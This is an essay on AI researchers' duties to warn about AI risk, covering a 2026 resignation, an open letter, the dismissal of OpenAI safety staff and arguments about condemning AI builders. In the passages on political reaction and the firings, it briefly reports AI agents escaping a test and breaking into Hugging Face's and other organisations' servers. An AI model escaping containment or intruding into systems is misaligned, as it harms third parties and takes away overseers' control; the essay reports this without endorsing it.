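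On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years researching how to train AI models at OpenAI and then Anthropic, announced that he was resigning. He wrote that the two companies were "gambling with our lives" by racing to build AI that improves itself. He was warning mainly about loss of control rather than misuse, but his resignation shows what an insider can achieve by leaving.

The announcement had more than 150 million views within two days, according to Fortune (2026). Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that Coxon left two months before any of his Anthropic shares would have vested, though he still had a stake in OpenAI. Giving up the shares made it harder to dismiss him as promoting the company. When the policy researcher Miles Brundage left OpenAI in 2024, he said it was partly because people often treat such warnings as hype when they come from industry (Fortune, 2024).

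Two people who stayed at Anthropic supported some of what Coxon said. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026) quotes Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's alignment science work, as putting the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10%. Samuel Marks, another team leader, said that companies keep building because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors.

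Coxon also wrote that neither company was acting responsibly. Neither replied immediately, but MPR News' *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026) notes that Anthropic had recently promised to put safety before speed when the two conflict. Coxon told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to keep up with its rivals, but that he feared it would under pressure.

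Politicians reacted quickly. The News International's *Anthropic insider's viral resignation reaches congress* (2026) says the resignation brought three senators from opposite ends of the AI debate behind the same bill. *AISN #81* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that the heads of leading AI companies called for a slowdown within days. In October, Coxon was due to give evidence to city lawmakers considering several AI bills, according to The Straits Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to appear at New York City hearing* (2026). We can't tell how much of this Coxon caused, because OpenAI and Anthropic had both admitted over the summer that their models had broken into other organisations' computers. Fortune's reporter complained that such posts leave the public anxious and unsure what to do.

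The July letter *Pacing the Frontier* was more cautious. It asked for the means to slow down later, but didn't ask anyone to slow down yet. The blogger thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, argues that this restraint is why so many senior people could sign it. The letter had 1,134 signatures on its first day, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026). OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it. One count put the signers at nearly 10% of Anthropic's staff, but about 3% of OpenAI's and 2% of Google DeepMind's.

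Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute objected that the letter plays down the danger. He wrote that if engineers disagreed about whether a bridge had a small or large chance of collapsing, somebody would close it at once, and a joint statement about how it could improve commutes would look bad. He is right that readers could finish the letter without learning that some signers fear human extinction. But a warning also has to persuade people with the power to act, and a blunter letter would probably have lost the companies' support. Coxon's resignation could be blunt because no one else had to sign it.

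In both cases, people chose to speak. Three OpenAI safety employees, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, lost their jobs in a dispute that outsiders still can't settle. Korbak and Balesni had worked on OpenAI's investigation of how its AI agents escaped from a test and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a website where people share AI models. Korbak was the technical contact for METR, an independent organisation that OpenAI had asked to examine the break-in.

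OpenAI says it found a pattern of misconduct and clear violations of its rules on handling information. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports the company's statement that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", but OpenAI has not published the details. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) gives the researchers' accounts. Korbak says the company told him in person that it fired him for how he had communicated with METR, which was his job. Wang says OpenAI accused her of looking at an executive's email. She says the company had given her access for recruiting and that she had asked it to remove the access when she no longer needed it. Balesni believes they lost their jobs for putting safety ahead of the company's short-term interests. In a joint letter, the three deny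 leaking concerns about a new model to the press and say that colleagues are now afraid to speak.

Even if OpenAI is right that the employees it dismissed broke its rules, the dismissals could frighten others into silence. A company that wants warnings from its staff therefore has a strong reason to let someone independent examine such a case. In 2024, current and former AI company employees had asked companies not to punish people who disclose risks publicly after internal channels have failed, according to Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024). A researcher can hardly have a duty to use a channel that will get her fired if a safer one would work as well, but she may have to accept being fired if many lives depend on her warning and no other channel exists.

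### Should people who advance AI be publicly condemned?

Some people who fear that AI will destroy humanity want society to treat those who build it as outcasts. One argued in an online discussion that people judge other people rather than abstract risks. If you say an industry is gambling with everyone's children but stay friendly with the people in it, he said, nobody will believe you mean it. He thought a decade of polite persuasion had failed, and pointed out that society had already made tobacco work shameful. He would also shun funders and many safety staff, but would welcome them back if they left and told the public what they had seen.

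An Anthropic researcher who works on making models more capable replied that most people at these companies think they are doing good. The researcher believed the work reduced the overall danger, but saw about a 25% chance that it was a horrible mistake. Others distinguished condemning the work from calling a person evil, which leaves them less room to change. Someone who worked on safety at OpenAI said that comparisons with Nazis made talking to the critics less appealing.

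A sincere belief can reduce a researcher's blame or increase it. Someone who carefully concludes that her work makes people safer, and turns out to be wrong, is less to blame because she was sincere. But one senior employee of an AI start-up reportedly put the chance of human extinction at about 50% and, when asked why he worked there, said that in the meantime he got to have a nice house and car. His conduct is worse because he sincerely believed in the danger.

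A middle view is that researchers are at fault when they fail to examine their reasons for doing the work. *Please don't criticize EAs who "sell out" to OpenAI and Anthropic* (Eevee, 2023) asks people not to judge safety staff at AI companies for their career choices, because outsiders seldom know the reasons for them. ("EAs" are members of the effective altruism movement, which tries to find the most effective ways to do good.) In reply, one commenter describes meeting an Anthropic developer who put the chance of disaster at 50%, worked on making models more capable, and seemed to have thought little about safety. Another says the best way to learn whether somebody has good reasons is to tell them politely that you think the work is harmful and listen to the answer.

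I think the middle view is the most accurate about blame. It fits legal and common-sense ideas of culpable ignorance, and it doesn't require us to decide whether everyone at a company is good or evil. Some of its supporters add that most people would also fail to examine a comfortable job. That makes the failure easier to understand, but people whose work could affect millions have a stronger duty than most of us to check their reasons.

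Whether to condemn anyone in public is a separate question. *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, by Newport, responds to what senior staff had said openly about their own company. Critics can fairly judge reasons given in public, but they know much less about a junior researcher who has never explained hers, so they should ask her first. Public condemnation might also drive out the most conscientious people and leave the work to everyone else. The case for condemning a researcher is even weaker when a stranger misused her result, since she usually did not expect it to kill anyone.

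### What if a protest changes nothing?

In February 2020 Joseph Redmon, who created YOLO, a popular system for recognising objects in images, said that he had stopped doing computer vision research. He loved the work but could no longer ignore its military uses and the threat to privacy. Two months later, other researchers published an improved version of YOLO.

The philosopher Thomas Hill argued in "Symbolic Protest and Calculated Silence" (1979) that people can have good reason to denounce a wrong even when doing so will not stop it, because they refuse to be associated with it. Redmon's decision makes sense on this view. If a researcher has a duty not to take part in something, she fulfils it by stopping, whatever others do next.

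A duty to warn or repair exists to protect other people, so a researcher can't fulfil it just by avoiding wrongdoing herself. She can't guarantee success, but a protest that fails may still have been well worth trying. A warning with a 1% chance of preventing an attack that would kill a million people saves 10,000 lives on average, even though it will appear to have changed nothing 99 times out of 100.

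Researchers should be blamed no more for bad luck when they give a warning than when they publish a paper. Suppose Ruth and Clara both learn of a planned attack and give the police the same detailed information, but only Clara's officer acts on it. Ruth has done as much as Clara, though she should try someone else if she still has time. If she could have told the police who was planning the attack but instead posted online that AI was dangerous, she would have failed in her duty, even if millions of people had read the post.
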